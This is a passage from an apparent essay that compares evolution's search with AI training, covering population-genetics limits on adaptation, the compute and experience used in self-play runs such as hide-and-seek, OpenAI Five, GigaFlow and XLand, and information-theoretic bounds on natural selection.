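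The speed depends on how far ahead the fittest cells are. Call their lead q, the number of useful mutations they carry beyond the average. The argument then has three steps:

1. The fittest group grows from a handful of cells to most of the population. Its advantage is qs at first and shrinks as the average catches up, so this takes about 2 ln(Ns)/(qs) generations. Average fitness rises by qs in that time.
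2. While it grows, the fittest group produces new mutants that are fitter still. A successful one appears about every ln(s/U)/(qs) generations and adds s to the fitness of the leaders.
3. In the long run the leaders and the average must advance at the same speed, or the lead would keep growing or shrinking. Setting the two speeds equal gives q ≈ 2 ln(Ns)/ln(s/U).

Population size appears only inside a logarithm. Adding more cells mainly adds average ones, whose mutations are wasted. It helps the leaders only indirectly, by giving them a little longer to pull ahead before the average catches up. Desai and Fisher's more careful calculation gives the gain in fitness per generation, v, as:

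v ≈ s² × [2 ln(Ns) − ln(s/U)] / ln²(s/U)

With s = 0.01 and U = 10^-5, the ratio s/U is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is 6.9. For a population of a million, ln(Ns) is 9.2 and the speed of adaptation, v, is 0.000024. For a population of a trillion, ln(Ns) is 23.0 and v is 0.000082. A population a million times larger therefore adapts only 3.4 times as fast.

Nearly all the extra useful mutations in a larger population are wasted. The population of a million produces ten per generation, but its average member gains one about every 410 generations, so about 4,000 arise for each one gained. In the population of a trillion, more than a billion arise for each one gained.

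The formula assumes that useful mutations never run out and that harmful ones can be ignored, but harmful mutations are much more common than useful ones. Jiang and colleagues simulated populations with both kinds and found that harmful mutations slow adaptation most when their effects are moderate. Selection quickly removes very harmful mutations, and nearly harmless ones do little damage even if they spread. In one set of simulations with 10,000 individuals and a high rate of moderately harmful mutations, average fitness slowly fell.

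### How sex raises the ceiling

Sex can combine useful mutations from different individuals. If one parent carries a mutation that improves eyesight and the other carries one that improves digestion, some of their offspring may inherit both, so neither mutation has to displace the other.

This works less well for mutations that lie close together on a chromosome. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, matching chromosomes swap stretches of DNA at points called crossovers. Crossovers soon separate distant genes, but nearby genes can stay together for hundreds of generations. Geneticists therefore measure chromosomes in Morgans. A stretch one Morgan long has one crossover per generation on average, and a centimorgan is a hundredth of a Morgan. Human chromosomes total about 35 Morgans.

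Weissman and Barton (2012), in *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, derived an approximate formula for a genome of R Morgans. If B is the rate that the population would have without interference, 2NUs, then:

beneficial mutations fixed per generation ≈ B / (1 + 2B/R)

When B is small compared with R, the rate of adaptation is close to B and so proportional to population size. As B grows, the rate levels off at R/2, which is one fixed mutation per centimorgan every 200 generations. For a human-sized map, this limit is 17.5 fixed mutations per generation.

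The table shows how many beneficial mutations become fixed in 1,000 generations, calculated from the formulas with the same values as before, s = 0.01 and U = 10^-5.

| Population size | No interference | Without sex | With sex, 35 Morgans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 200 | 2.4 | about 200 |
| 10^8 | 20,000 | 4.3 | about 9,000 |
| 10^10 | 2 million | 6.3 | about 17,000 |
| 10^12 | 200 million | 8.2 | 17,500 |

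Sex makes adaptation about 80 times faster in a population of a million and about 2,000 times faster in a population of a trillion, but at that size further population growth adds almost nothing.

The ceiling does not depend on how useful the mutations are. A spreading mutation interferes with new ones within roughly s Morgans for roughly 1/s generations. Crossovers separate it from mutations further away before it finishes spreading. A mutation with s = 0.01 therefore affects about one centimorgan for about 100 generations, while one with s = 0.1 affects about ten centimorgans for about ten generations. The differences in distance and time cancel. A longer genetic map raises the ceiling because it lets more mutations spread at once.

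In Weissman and Barton's simulations, the rate of adaptation kept rising above R/2, but very slowly. In one case, interference cut a new mutation's chance of fixation about 15-fold, which still left it roughly twice as high as the formula predicted. The model is optimistic in other ways, since it leaves out harmful mutations and assumes a constant supply of useful ones.

Weissman and Barton estimate that fruit flies are probably well below the ceiling, although interference may still matter in parts of the genome where crossovers are rare. They also cite work suggesting that interference slows the adaptation of HIV about fourfold during chronic infection.

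Even occasional sex can speed up adaptation considerably. *The rate of adaptation in large sexual populations with linear chromosomes* (2013) estimates that yeast may escape much of the interference between beneficial mutations by mating only about once in 25,000 generations. According to *Rate of Adaptation in Large Sexual Populations* (2011), the speed of adaptation in large populations with limited recombination grows with the logarithm of population size but with the square of the recombination rate. Doubling the recombination rate therefore makes such a population adapt about four times as fast, while doubling its size has hardly any effect.

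The human lineage probably adapted at a rate far below its ceiling. With a population of 10,000 and the bacterial values of s and U, it would have fixed one beneficial mutation every 500 generations, or about 480 since the split from chimpanzees. Nobody knows the value of U for human ancestors, but even if it was 100 times higher than in bacteria, the rate would have been about 1% of the ceiling. In a population that small, the rate of adaptation would have increased almost in proportion to the number of individuals.

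### Changes that need several mutations together

The mutations discussed so far are each useful by themselves, but some improvements need two or more mutations that do nothing, or do harm, until they occur together. For example, a new chemical signal may be useless without a matching receptor. Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape where similar genomes are close together. If the intermediate steps of a change are harmful, the population must cross a fitness valley to make it.

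Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how long this takes without sex. If an improvement needs two mutations, each with a rate μ, and the first has no effect by itself, the expected wait in a large population is approximately:

generations ≈ 1 / (N × μ × √(μs))

Suppose μ is 10^-9 and the finished combination has an advantage of 0.01. The first mutation arises in a single cell, whose descendants usually die out within a few generations. The lineage has about a 1/T chance of lasting T generations, and if it does, it typically has about T members. This gives it about T² opportunities for the second mutation. Each opportunity has about a 1 in 10^11 chance of producing a double mutant that survives drift, so the lineage needs to last about 316,000 generations and grow to about 316,000 cells.

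The expected wait for the change is about 32 million generations in a population of 10 million, and about 3 million generations in a population of 100 million. Here a tenfold increase in population cuts the wait about tenfold, as in the simple case at the start.

Populations much smaller than 316,000 rarely contain a lineage of the necessary size. At this mutation rate, they usually have to wait about a billion generations for drift to fix the first mutation, whatever their size.

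Large populations can also evolve improvements that need more than two mutations. If an improvement needs three and the first two have no effect, success for each new single mutant is only about 56 times less likely than in the two-mutation case, far from the billion times one might expect. But this requires a population well above 18 million, because the first lineage has to grow much larger.

Adaptation takes much longer when an intermediate mutation is harmful. If the first mutation reduces fitness by 1%, the wait in a population of 100 million rises from 3 million generations to about 10 billion.

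Populations that could cross a fitness valley often have easier improvements available too. Ochs and Desai (2014), in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*, modelled populations that could gain either a single beneficial mutation or a fitter combination of mutations whose first step was harmful. They assumed that taking one route closed off the other. As population size increased, the chance of crossing the valley fell and then rose again. In very small populations, drift could fix the harmful first mutation. In medium-sized ones, the single beneficial mutation usually took over. In very large ones, the fitter combination could arise before the single beneficial mutation had taken over.

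Sex changes this result, because it can break up combinations of mutations as well as create them. In *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010) give an example with 100 million individuals and two mutations that each slightly reduce fitness alone but together raise it by 5%. Recombining the two genes in about 2.5% of offspring made the expected wait for the successful pair about 20 times shorter than without sex. With much more frequent recombination, the wait was about 200 times longer.

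Genes on different chromosomes recombine in half of all offspring, so many combinations in animals fall into the second group. If the single mutations in such a combination are substantially harmful, the waiting time grows exponentially with population size, because drift in a larger population is less likely to make the mutations common enough for the pair to occur together regularly and spread. Making the population ten times larger can turn a long wait into an effectively endless one.

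### Speed and final fitness

On a rugged fitness landscape, which has many separate peaks, the population that gains fitness fastest does not always reach the highest fitness. A large population produces almost every available single mutation and tends to fix the one that raises fitness most. That mutation may lead to a low peak, where every further single mutation is harmful. A smaller population may miss that mutation, fix a less beneficial one and so reach a higher peak.

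Handel and Rozen (2009), in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, simulated adaptation in bacterial populations that started each growth cycle with 100, 10,000 or 1,000,000 cells. They created 50 fitness landscapes and ran 100 simulations on each landscape for every population size. Each genome could mutate into 50 others in a single step.

On the most rugged landscapes, the medium populations finished with higher fitness than the large ones in about 22% of comparisons, ranging from 2% on some landscapes to 54% on another. The small populations finished ahead of the large ones in only 0.3%, mostly because they were still climbing when the simulations ended. They had about 29 useful mutations left on average, while nearly all the large populations had reached a peak. On almost smooth landscapes, the medium populations lost their advantage.

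Large populations therefore usually did better, even on rugged landscapes. But the simulations also show that speed is an incomplete measure of a search, and that several medium-sized populations may find peaks that one large population misses. Little is known about how rugged natural landscapes are.

### Evidence from the laboratory

Biologists can test these predictions with microbes, which reproduce quickly and can be grown in populations of a chosen size. De Visser, Zeyl and colleagues (1999), in *Diminishing Returns from Mutation Supply Rate in Asexual Populations*, compared populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that differed in size and mutation rate. Adaptation sped up roughly in proportion to the supply of mutations only in some cases, such as when populations were small or already well adapted to their environment. In other cases, the benefit of extra mutations levelled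 off.

Pepin and Wichman (2008) point out in *Experimental evolution and genome sequencing reveal variation in levels of clonal interference* that clonal interference is only one possible explanation for a plateau like this. A mutation takes longer to spread through a large population even when no other mutations compete with it. The population may also run out of useful mutations or get stuck on a low fitness peak.

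Researchers looked directly for interference, in which lineages with different useful mutations compete, by sequencing the genomes of a virus that infects bacteria. They let nine virus populations evolve, each of which grew to several billion per flask. Six had plenty of calcium, and three had very little. They found interference in five of the six populations with plenty of calcium but in none of the three with little, although these were similar in size. The low-calcium environment seems to have offered fewer ways to improve, so fewer competing lineages arose. Population size alone therefore does not determine how much interference occurs.

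In *Sex Releases the Speed Limit on Evolution*, Colegrave (2002) tested how sex affects adaptation in a single-celled alga. Sex sped up adaptation more in larger populations, as the theory predicts.

Adapting to several challenges at once may also slow progress on each. Merlo, Sprouffske and colleagues (2020), in *Application of simultaneous selective pressures slows adaptation*, grew yeast for about 500 generations with a shortage of one nutrient or of three. Yeast short of one nutrient evolved to cope better with that shortage. Yeast short of all three improved on the combination, but showed no significant improvement on two of the three individual shortages. The evidence is weak because each treatment had only two populations. If the pattern holds more widely, selection for disease resistance or digestion could slow the evolution of better brains, however large the population.

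The longest-running experiment of this kind began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started 12 populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain. Each day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture into a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose. The bacteria grow from about 5 million cells to about 500 million, which takes between six and seven generations, and then run out of glucose. The team regularly freezes samples so it can revive earlier bacteria and have them compete against their descendants. Fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly, but Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski reported in 2013 that it was still rising after 50,000 generations.

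The growth medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Any cell that could use it would have a large untouched food supply. None of the 12 populations evolved this ability for more than 30,000 generations. By about generation 31,500, citrate-using bacteria had appeared in one of them.

By that time, each flask population had produced about 2.4 × 10^12 cells, which equals the upper limit for the number of individuals in the human lineage since it split from chimpanzees. The 12 populations together had produced nearly 3 × 10^13 cells, but 11 of them had still not evolved the change.

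In *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli* (2008), Blount, Borland and Lenski used the frozen samples to find out why. If the change depended on a single very rare mutation, bacteria from any point in the population's history should have been equally likely to produce it. The team found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10^12 cells of the ancestral strain, or among 9 × 10^12 cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations did produce them, a statistically significant difference. At least one earlier mutation, present by about generation 20,000, had made the change much more likely.

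The evolution of citrate use fits the idea that some improvements need several mutations, but it is not a clear case of valley crossing. The earlier mutations may have spread because they were useful in other ways. In that case, the population reached citrate use through a series of useful steps that the other 11 populations happened not to take.

The long wait for citrate use in Lenski's experiment also depended on how strongly the conditions selected for it. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) selected for citrate use more directly and obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations and others within 100. With this stronger and more sustained selection, the change took far fewer cells than the trillions it took in Lenski's flasks.

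### Why organisms and years are not interchangeable

Multiplying the number of organisms by the number of years makes the two interchangeable, so a population ten times larger counts as doing as much searching in one year as the smaller one does in ten.

In large populations without sex, the number of beneficial mutations fixed is far from proportional to the total number of organisms produced. A population of a million that lasts a billion generations and a population of a trillion that lasts a thousand generations each produce 10^15 organisms. With the values used earlier, s = 0.01 and U = 10^-5, Desai and Fisher's formula predicts that the first fixes about 2.4 million beneficial mutations and the second about 8, provided that useful mutations do not run out.

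The history of life consists mostly of microbes in very large populations, so a total of 10^39 or 10^40 cells greatly overstates how much adaptation occurred. There is less reason to discount the length of that history, because fixed mutations accumulate in proportion to the number of generations in both small and large populations. But generation length varies greatly, from less than four hours in Lenski's bacteria to about 25 years in humans.

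Multiplying organisms by generations is a better measure of evolution's search for a single animal lineage with a small population, such as human ancestors. Their adaptation was probably limited by the supply of useful mutations, so each additional individual helped speed it up. The product also works for some rare combinations of mutations in large microbial populations, because the expected wait for them falls in proportion to population size.

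An estimate of how much search evolution needed to produce intelligence therefore depends on what kinds of genetic changes were involved. If intelligence came from a long series of small improvements, the relevant quantities are the number of generations in the lineage and, below the interference threshold, its population size. If it required rare combinations of changes, population size would matter more, but in sexual animals a larger population can make some of those combinations harder to reach.

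## What self-play runs spend in agents, episodes and computation

A self-play run can include hundreds of millions of games while training a single network, so the number of games is a poor guide to how many designs it tried. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek study, for example, Baker and colleagues recorded roughly how many games their agents had played when each new strategy appeared, but all the agents used the same weights.

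### The rules of hide-and-seek

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated physical world with randomly placed walls and rooms, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

An episode lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each step after that, every hider scores +1 if no seeker can see any hider, and −1 otherwise. Seekers score the opposite. An agent that strays outside an 18-metre square loses 10 points. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

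One policy network controlled all the hiders and seekers. Each agent ran its own copy, with its own view and its own memory of the game so far. A second network, used only in training, received the state of the whole world and estimated how much reward each agent could expect. When the researchers limited this second network to what the agent could see, training with the same amount of computation never got past the third of the six stages listed below.

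The researchers also tried giving each agent its own weights. Those agents went through all six stages too, but they needed more games.

### Six stages of strategy

1. The seekers learn to chase and the hiders learn to run away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders build shelters. They push boxes together or against walls and lock them in place.
3. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers drag ramps to the shelters and climb in.
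4. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before they build.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.
6. The hiders respond by locking every box before they build.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Agents can ride a box, which the researchers call box surfing, because a quirk in the simulation lets an agent push itself along without touching the ground, and a box it is gripping moves with it.

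In a separate test of scale, the default run took 34 hours and 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames, to reach the fourth stage. At that speed, 380 million episodes would take about four days.

Each gradient step in the default run used a batch of 64,000 short pieces of play. With batches of 32,000, the agents needed only slightly more episodes, though training took longer. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, training never converged.

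Variety in the training environment mattered as well as scale. When the researchers removed the walls but still randomised everything else, only four stages appeared. When they also fixed the team sizes, the boxes and the starting positions, only two appeared.

Small changes to the task could also greatly increase the amount of training needed to learn a skill. In one variant, hiders earned extra points for eating food that reappeared at random within a central square, so they needed a shelter large enough to cover the square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the play area's, the hiders learned to build one after about 15 billion samples of play. At a fifth, they needed about 45 billion. At a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves.

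### Whether the skills carried over

Baker and colleagues tested the trained agents on five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with networks that started from random weights and with networks pretrained by rewarding an agent for reaching unfamiliar situations.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the networks trained from scratch and the exploration-trained networks on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. In building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same final score as the networks trained from scratch but learned a little more slowly. They were slightly worse than the exploration-trained networks at remembering how many boxes had gone behind a wall on each side.

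The shelter result is surprising because building shelters was the hiders' main skill. The researchers think the agents learned skills that were too closely tied to hide-and-seek to reuse easily.

Comparing agents from different stages gives some support to this explanation. On the task of locking a box and returning, agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first. But on the tasks that involved moving objects, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as later ones. More rounds of competition made the agents' play more elaborate but did not make them generally better at handling boxes.

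Baker and colleagues called the study a proof of concept and thought this version of the game would probably not produce a seventh stage. They hoped more varied environments, where agents have to use a skill in many contexts, would produce skills that transfer better. They also wanted learning methods that need less experience.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, the program that beat the Dota 2 world champions, trained for 180 days spread over ten months. Berner and colleagues estimate that this took 770 ± 50 petaFLOP/s-days of computation. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 FLOP per second for a whole day, so the total is:

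770 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP

This figure covers only the processors that calculated the gradient steps, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. A similar number of graphics processors (GPUs) ran the network during games, so the full figure may be about twice as high, not counting the ordinary processors that ran Dota 2.

Much of this computation went into training while the team was still adding inputs and actions and the makers of Dota 2 were releasing new versions of the game. To avoid starting again, the researchers transferred the trained weights into a modified network more than twenty times. After beating the champions, they trained a new network, called Rerun, from scratch with the final settings. This took 150 petaFLOP/s-days, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the original. Finding a working method therefore took several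 times as much computation as using it once it was known.

The amount of play can be estimated from the number and size of the gradient steps. By April 2019, the system had published about 220,000 versions of the weights, with 32 gradient steps between versions, or about 7 million steps in total. Each step used between 1 and 3 million time steps of play, and each time step covered 0.133 seconds of the game. That comes to roughly 30,000 to 90,000 years of play by one team, or somewhat less if the system used much of the data more than once.

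### GigaFlow and XLand

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a large run from Apple. Each world in its simulator, GigaFlow, holds up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, each trying to reach its own destination without a collision. A full training run covers more than a trillion agent steps, equivalent to 1.6 billion kilometres or 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on eight GPUs. At the stated cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run costs under $8,000.

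The researchers tested the policy at several points in training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the vehicles left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, those in the far lane sometimes merged, and after 100 billion they all merged reliably. The policy needed a trillion steps to master a harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights. With settings that put safety first, the trained vehicles averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, although only in simulation.

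*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to get results similar to GigaFlow's with different software and several changes to the training, but the resulting policies did not match GigaFlow's performance. Because this was not an exact replication, it casts little doubt on the original result, but it suggests that a broadly similar method is not enough to reproduce it.

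DeepMind's XLand trains agents on many games instead of one. A program generates both the simulated 3D worlds where the games take place and the goals, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained five successive generations of agents. The final agent had trained on 700,000 different games and scored at least some reward in every test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had not trained on.

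Some of XLand's test runs lasted 20 billion steps per agent, or about 22 million episodes of 900 steps each. Each agent used eight of Google's TPUv3 chips and processed about 50,000 steps per second, so such a run takes between four and five days.

The table's figures for OpenAI Five and Rerun come from Berner and colleagues' estimates. The upper limits for GigaFlow and XLand assume the chips ran at full speed throughout, which they almost certainly did not. The hide-and-seek figure uses a rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight for each step of experience. It is a minimum, since the system learned from the same experience more than once.

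| Run | Networks learning at once | Amount of play | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide-and-seek, up to box surfing | 1 | 380 million episodes | over 3 × 10^18 |
| XLand test run | a population | 22 million episodes per agent | under 4 × 10^20 per agent |
| GigaFlow | 1 | 9,500 years | under 2 × 10^21 |
| Rerun | 1 | about 7,000 years of play by one team | 1.3 × 10^22, gradient steps only |
| OpenAI Five | 1 | roughly 30,000 to 90,000 years of play by one team | 6.7 × 10^22, gradient steps only |

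Most of these programs had help with perception. OpenAI Five, GigaFlow and the hide-and-seek agents received the positions of nearby objects as numbers instead of having to work them out from images. Berner and colleagues avoided images partly because drawing every frame would have required many times more computation. XLand's agents learned from images. So do the agents in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), but their training method replaces reinforcement learning with a form of imitation to reduce the experience needed. A comparison with evolution should allow for the help most programs had with perception, because animals also had to evolve the ability to see.

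Episodes also vary too much to serve as a common unit. A Dota 2 game lasts about 20,000 time steps, over 80 times as many as an episode of hide-and-seek. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, plays chess, shogi and Go, which have much shorter games. A chess game usually lasts about 80 moves, but AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before choosing each move, so a short game can still take a lot of computation.

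### A billion lives in hide-and-seek

If teams of one, two and three agents are equally common, a game of hide-and-seek has four agents on average. Counting each agent's part in an episode as one life, the number of lives before box surfing appeared is:

380 million episodes × 4 agents ≈ 1.5 × 10^9 lives

The human lineage has had about 2.4 × 10^9 effective lives in the 6 million years since it split from the chimpanzee lineage. Four days of hide-and-seek training come close to that number.

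The two numbers are close only because they count lives of very different lengths. A hide-and-seek agent lives for 240 time steps, and a seeker cannot move for the first 96. A human life of 30 years lasts nearly a billion seconds. If each time step counts as one second, all 1.5 billion hide-and-seek lives together last about as long as 385 such human lives.

On the same basis, GigaFlow's 9,500 years of driving equal a little over 300 such lives. OpenAI Five controlled five heroes at once, so its total is about 5,000 to 15,000 lives. These are large amounts of experience for one network but tiny next to that of all human ancestors over 6 million years.

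The hide-and-seek lives also tested only successive versions of one network, whereas nearly every human ancestor had a different genome.

### What population size means for one network

GigaFlow can run 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 agents in each, for a total of up to about 5.8 million agents. All of them use the same network, which has about six million weights, so the population has only one design despite its millions of agents.

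The extra bodies help by making the gradient estimate more accurate. Batch size is a little like effective population size (Ne) in this respect, because chance affects the result more when either is small. This may be why the hide-and-seek runs with small batches failed.

Larger batches bring diminishing returns, as larger populations do in evolution. Useful mutations interfere with each other in large populations, while in self-play, more games at the same weights add little once the gradient estimate is fairly accurate. Berner and colleagues found that a batch eight times larger than their baseline reached a given skill level in about 2.5 times fewer updates. Each update used eight times as much play, so the total play needed rose about threefold. The test covered only early training, and the researchers did not adjust other settings for each batch size. They also saw signs that larger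 batches help more as agents become more skilled.

One could also count the versions a network passes through. OpenAI Five had about 220,000 published versions, each a slight modification of the one before. These versions resemble a line of ancestors more than a population, because they did not all compete to be the parent of the next version.

### Old opponents and varied behaviour

OpenAI Five played some of its games against past versions of itself. The system saved every tenth version as a possible opponent, about 22,000 over the whole run. It gave each saved version a score and lowered that score whenever the current network won. It picked lower-scoring versions less often, so training concentrated on the old opponents that were still hard to beat.

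Ecologists have a way to count types that are not equally common. They take the chance that two randomly chosen individuals belong to the same type, and divide one by it. For ten equally common types, the chance is 0.1 and the effective number is ten. OpenAI Five met its latest version in 80% of games, so two randomly chosen games had the same opponent at least 64% of the time:

effective number of opponents ≤ 1 / 0.8² ≈ 1.6

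By this measure, the 22,000 saved versions therefore gave the network no more variety than 1.6 equally common opponents. The measure probably understates their value, since even occasional games against old versions help prevent forgetting. But the saved versions did not learn or pass anything on. They were part of the network's environment, as predators and parasites were for human ancestors.

Designers can also make copies of one network behave differently. In GigaFlow, each agent receives its own random settings for how much weight it gives to comfort, staying in lane or obeying red lights, so some drive cautiously and a few drive against traffic. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) likewise uses one policy for up to 64 agents in a scene.

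Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) warn in *TerraZero* that a network playing only against copies of itself may settle into symmetrical behaviour that works badly with other agents. They randomise their driving agents' rewards and handling, and add traffic that follows fixed rules. They call this population play, although only one network learns. Their planner, trained on 16 GPUs, scored 94.2 on a standard driving benchmark, slightly above GigaFlow's 93.8. Training with varied agents can evidently produce a good score on such a benchmark without many learning networks.

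### Leagues and populations

DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, using a league of several networks with separate weights. Some of the networks were trained to beat particular groups of the others. Berner and colleagues, who worked on OpenAI Five at the same time, describe AlphaStar's scale as similar to OpenAI Five's or slightly larger.

The number of designs in a league is the number of networks learning at one time, plus any frozen versions if they count as opponents. These networks resemble separate species evolving in response to one another more than members of one species, because they do not inherit each other's tactics. If one network discovers a useful tactic, the others have to learn to beat it or discover it for themselves.

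Population-based training is closer to natural selection within a species. In XLand, each agent in a population learns by gradient steps on its own selection of tasks. From time to time, the system compares agents on a separate set of tasks. If one agent is better than another on some measures and no worse on the rest, the system copies its weights over the weaker agent's. It also copies the settings that control which tasks the agent trains on and how fast it learns, with small random changes.

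The weights therefore pass from parent to offspring, and the population size is the number of agents. Mutation changes only the settings, and gradient steps improve the weights. Chance has less influence than in a wild population of the same size, because a weak agent cannot replace a strong one just by happening to reproduce, though it could still benefit from a lucky score in the comparison.

Each new generation in XLand begins with a fresh population of networks, which first learn to imitate the best agent of the previous generation. That agent also joins the pool of opponents. Because the new networks imitate only one agent, the change of generation is an extreme bottleneck, however large the old population was.

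Stooke and colleagues measured how much the copying between agents contributed. They trained eight agents with different settings but never let one replace another, and the best agent performed about 20% worse than with population-based training. When they kept the copying but stopped adapting the tasks to each agent's ability, performance fell by about 65%, so the choice of tasks mattered much more in that experiment than selection among networks.

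## How much each trial teaches under selection and under gradient learning

An organism's life and an episode of self-play both end in an outcome, but those outcomes can differ greatly in how much they improve the next design. Information theory lets us compare them by measuring how many bits of information each outcome provides, where one bit halves the number of possibilities.

### Measuring the information in a genome

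Chris Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, imagines an imprisoned geneticist, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She releases the last generation, and her colleague Bob catches one fly and reads its genome. Whatever Bob learns must come from Alice's choices of which flies to breed, so he learns nothing from stretches of DNA shaped by genetic drift.

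Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure information by comparing evolution under selection with neutral evolution, in which no variant has an advantage:

D = sum over all outcomes of ψ × log2(ψ / φ)

Here φ is the probability of an outcome under neutral evolution and ψ is its probability under selection. Suppose each of the four DNA letters is equally likely at a site under neutral evolution. If selection always produces a G there, D is log2(1/0.25), or 2 bits. If selection only raises the chance of a G to 40% and leaves each of the other letters at 20%, D is 0.08 bits, and a second population evolving under the same conditions would often end up with a different letter.

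The same formula applies to traits, such as how an animal's brain is wired. An animal's traits cannot contain more information than its genome, so a limit on the genome also limits how precisely selection can shape a brain.

### Early speed limits

The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, related the information gained to its cost in fitness. While a better variant spreads, the population's average fitness is below that of the carriers. Adding up this shortfall over the generations gives the cost of the change. In a simple model without drift, taking a variant from one in 1,000 to the whole population costs ln(1,000), or 6.9, whether its advantage is large or small. The gain is log2(1,000), or 10 bits. The ratio between the two is always the same, which gives the formula in Kimura's earlier paper,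 *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960):

bits per generation = cost per generation / ln 2

Kimura estimated the cost of selection at 0.199 per generation, so the gain is about 0.29 bits per generation. He put the total over the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period at around 10^8 bits, or about 12 megabytes. That is close to the 10 megabytes that Baum allowed for the human genome's effective content.

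In 1995, R. P. Worden argued for a similar limit, usually a small fraction of a bit per generation. The essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* illustrates this kind of reasoning with two parents who have 16 children, two of whom survive to breed. Reducing 16 children to two takes three halvings, so selection supplies 3 bits. According to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Worden's limit applies to the species as a whole, so a million couples would still gain only 3 bits between them.

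In 1999, the physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer using a model in which a genome is a list of G positions, each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number that are right. The population gains at most about one bit per generation if mutation is the only source of variation, but it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation if individuals also exchange genes through sex.

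Sex makes this difference because it increases the variation among individuals. With 10,000 positions, half of them right, individuals in a well-mixed population typically differ from the average by about 50 right positions. Breeding from the better half then raises the average by about 40 in one generation. Clones differ from one another only by their latest few mutations, so selecting among them raises the average much less.

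MacKay assumed that each position contributes to fitness independently. In real genomes, the effect of one gene often depends on others, and sex can break up good combinations. His result still rules out a universal limit of a few bits per species per generation, because his model exceeds that limit.

### A bound for any population

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that covers populations with and without sex:

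ΔD ≤ k × N × ⟨C⟩

ΔD is the information gained in one generation, in bits. N is the number of individuals. k is the number of parents selection picks for each offspring, which is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction. C measures how much individuals differ in fitness, and the angle brackets mean an average over the courses evolution could have taken.

C is the sum, over all genotypes, of:

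share of the population × relative fitness × log2(relative fitness)

Relative fitness is an individual's expected number of offspring divided by the population average. If the better half of a population has all the offspring, that half has a relative fitness of 2 and the rest have 0. C is then 0.5 × 2 × log2(2), or 1 bit.

Natural differences are usually smaller. Suppose half of a population of 100 bacteria carry a variant that gives them 10% more offspring. The carriers' relative fitness is 1.048 and the others' is 0.952, so C is about 0.0016. The bound is 1 × 100 × 0.0016, or 0.16 bits per generation.

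The formula contains N because a generation of N offspring involves kN separate choices of a parent. Fitness differences shift the odds of each choice, and C measures that shift in bits. Dividing the bound by N shows that one life can add at most k⟨C⟩ bits of information on average.

### Weak selection is cheap and strong selection is fast

How close a population comes to the bound depends on the strength of selection. Without selection, a new mutation in a population of 100 has a 1% chance of fixation. If a breeder lets only the mutant reproduce, fixation is certain in one generation, and the population gains log2(100), or 6.6, bits of information. C is also 6.6, so the population gains one bit per unit of C.

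If the mutation has an advantage of 0.1%, its chance of fixation rises from 1% to about 1.1%, a gain of only 0.00007 bits. But the total cost is about 0.0000007, so the population gains about 100 bits per unit of cost. In general, the maximum is N bits per unit of cost, and only weak selection approaches it.

Hledík and colleagues explain the difference by separating how a variant spreads from the final result, and only the final result counts as information in the genome. Strong selection makes a variant spread much faster than it would by chance, and much of the selection goes into that speed. Kimura and Worden left out drift, which is why their limits were so much tighter.

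A single weakly selected position has almost no effect on an animal, but thousands together can matter. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals that exchanged genes freely. Each individual had 1,000 positions, and the better variant at each position gave a 1% advantage. Selection needed only 0.0012 bits per generation to keep 88 bits in the genome. Each position held 0.088 bits, so the better variant was present about two-thirds of the time instead of half.

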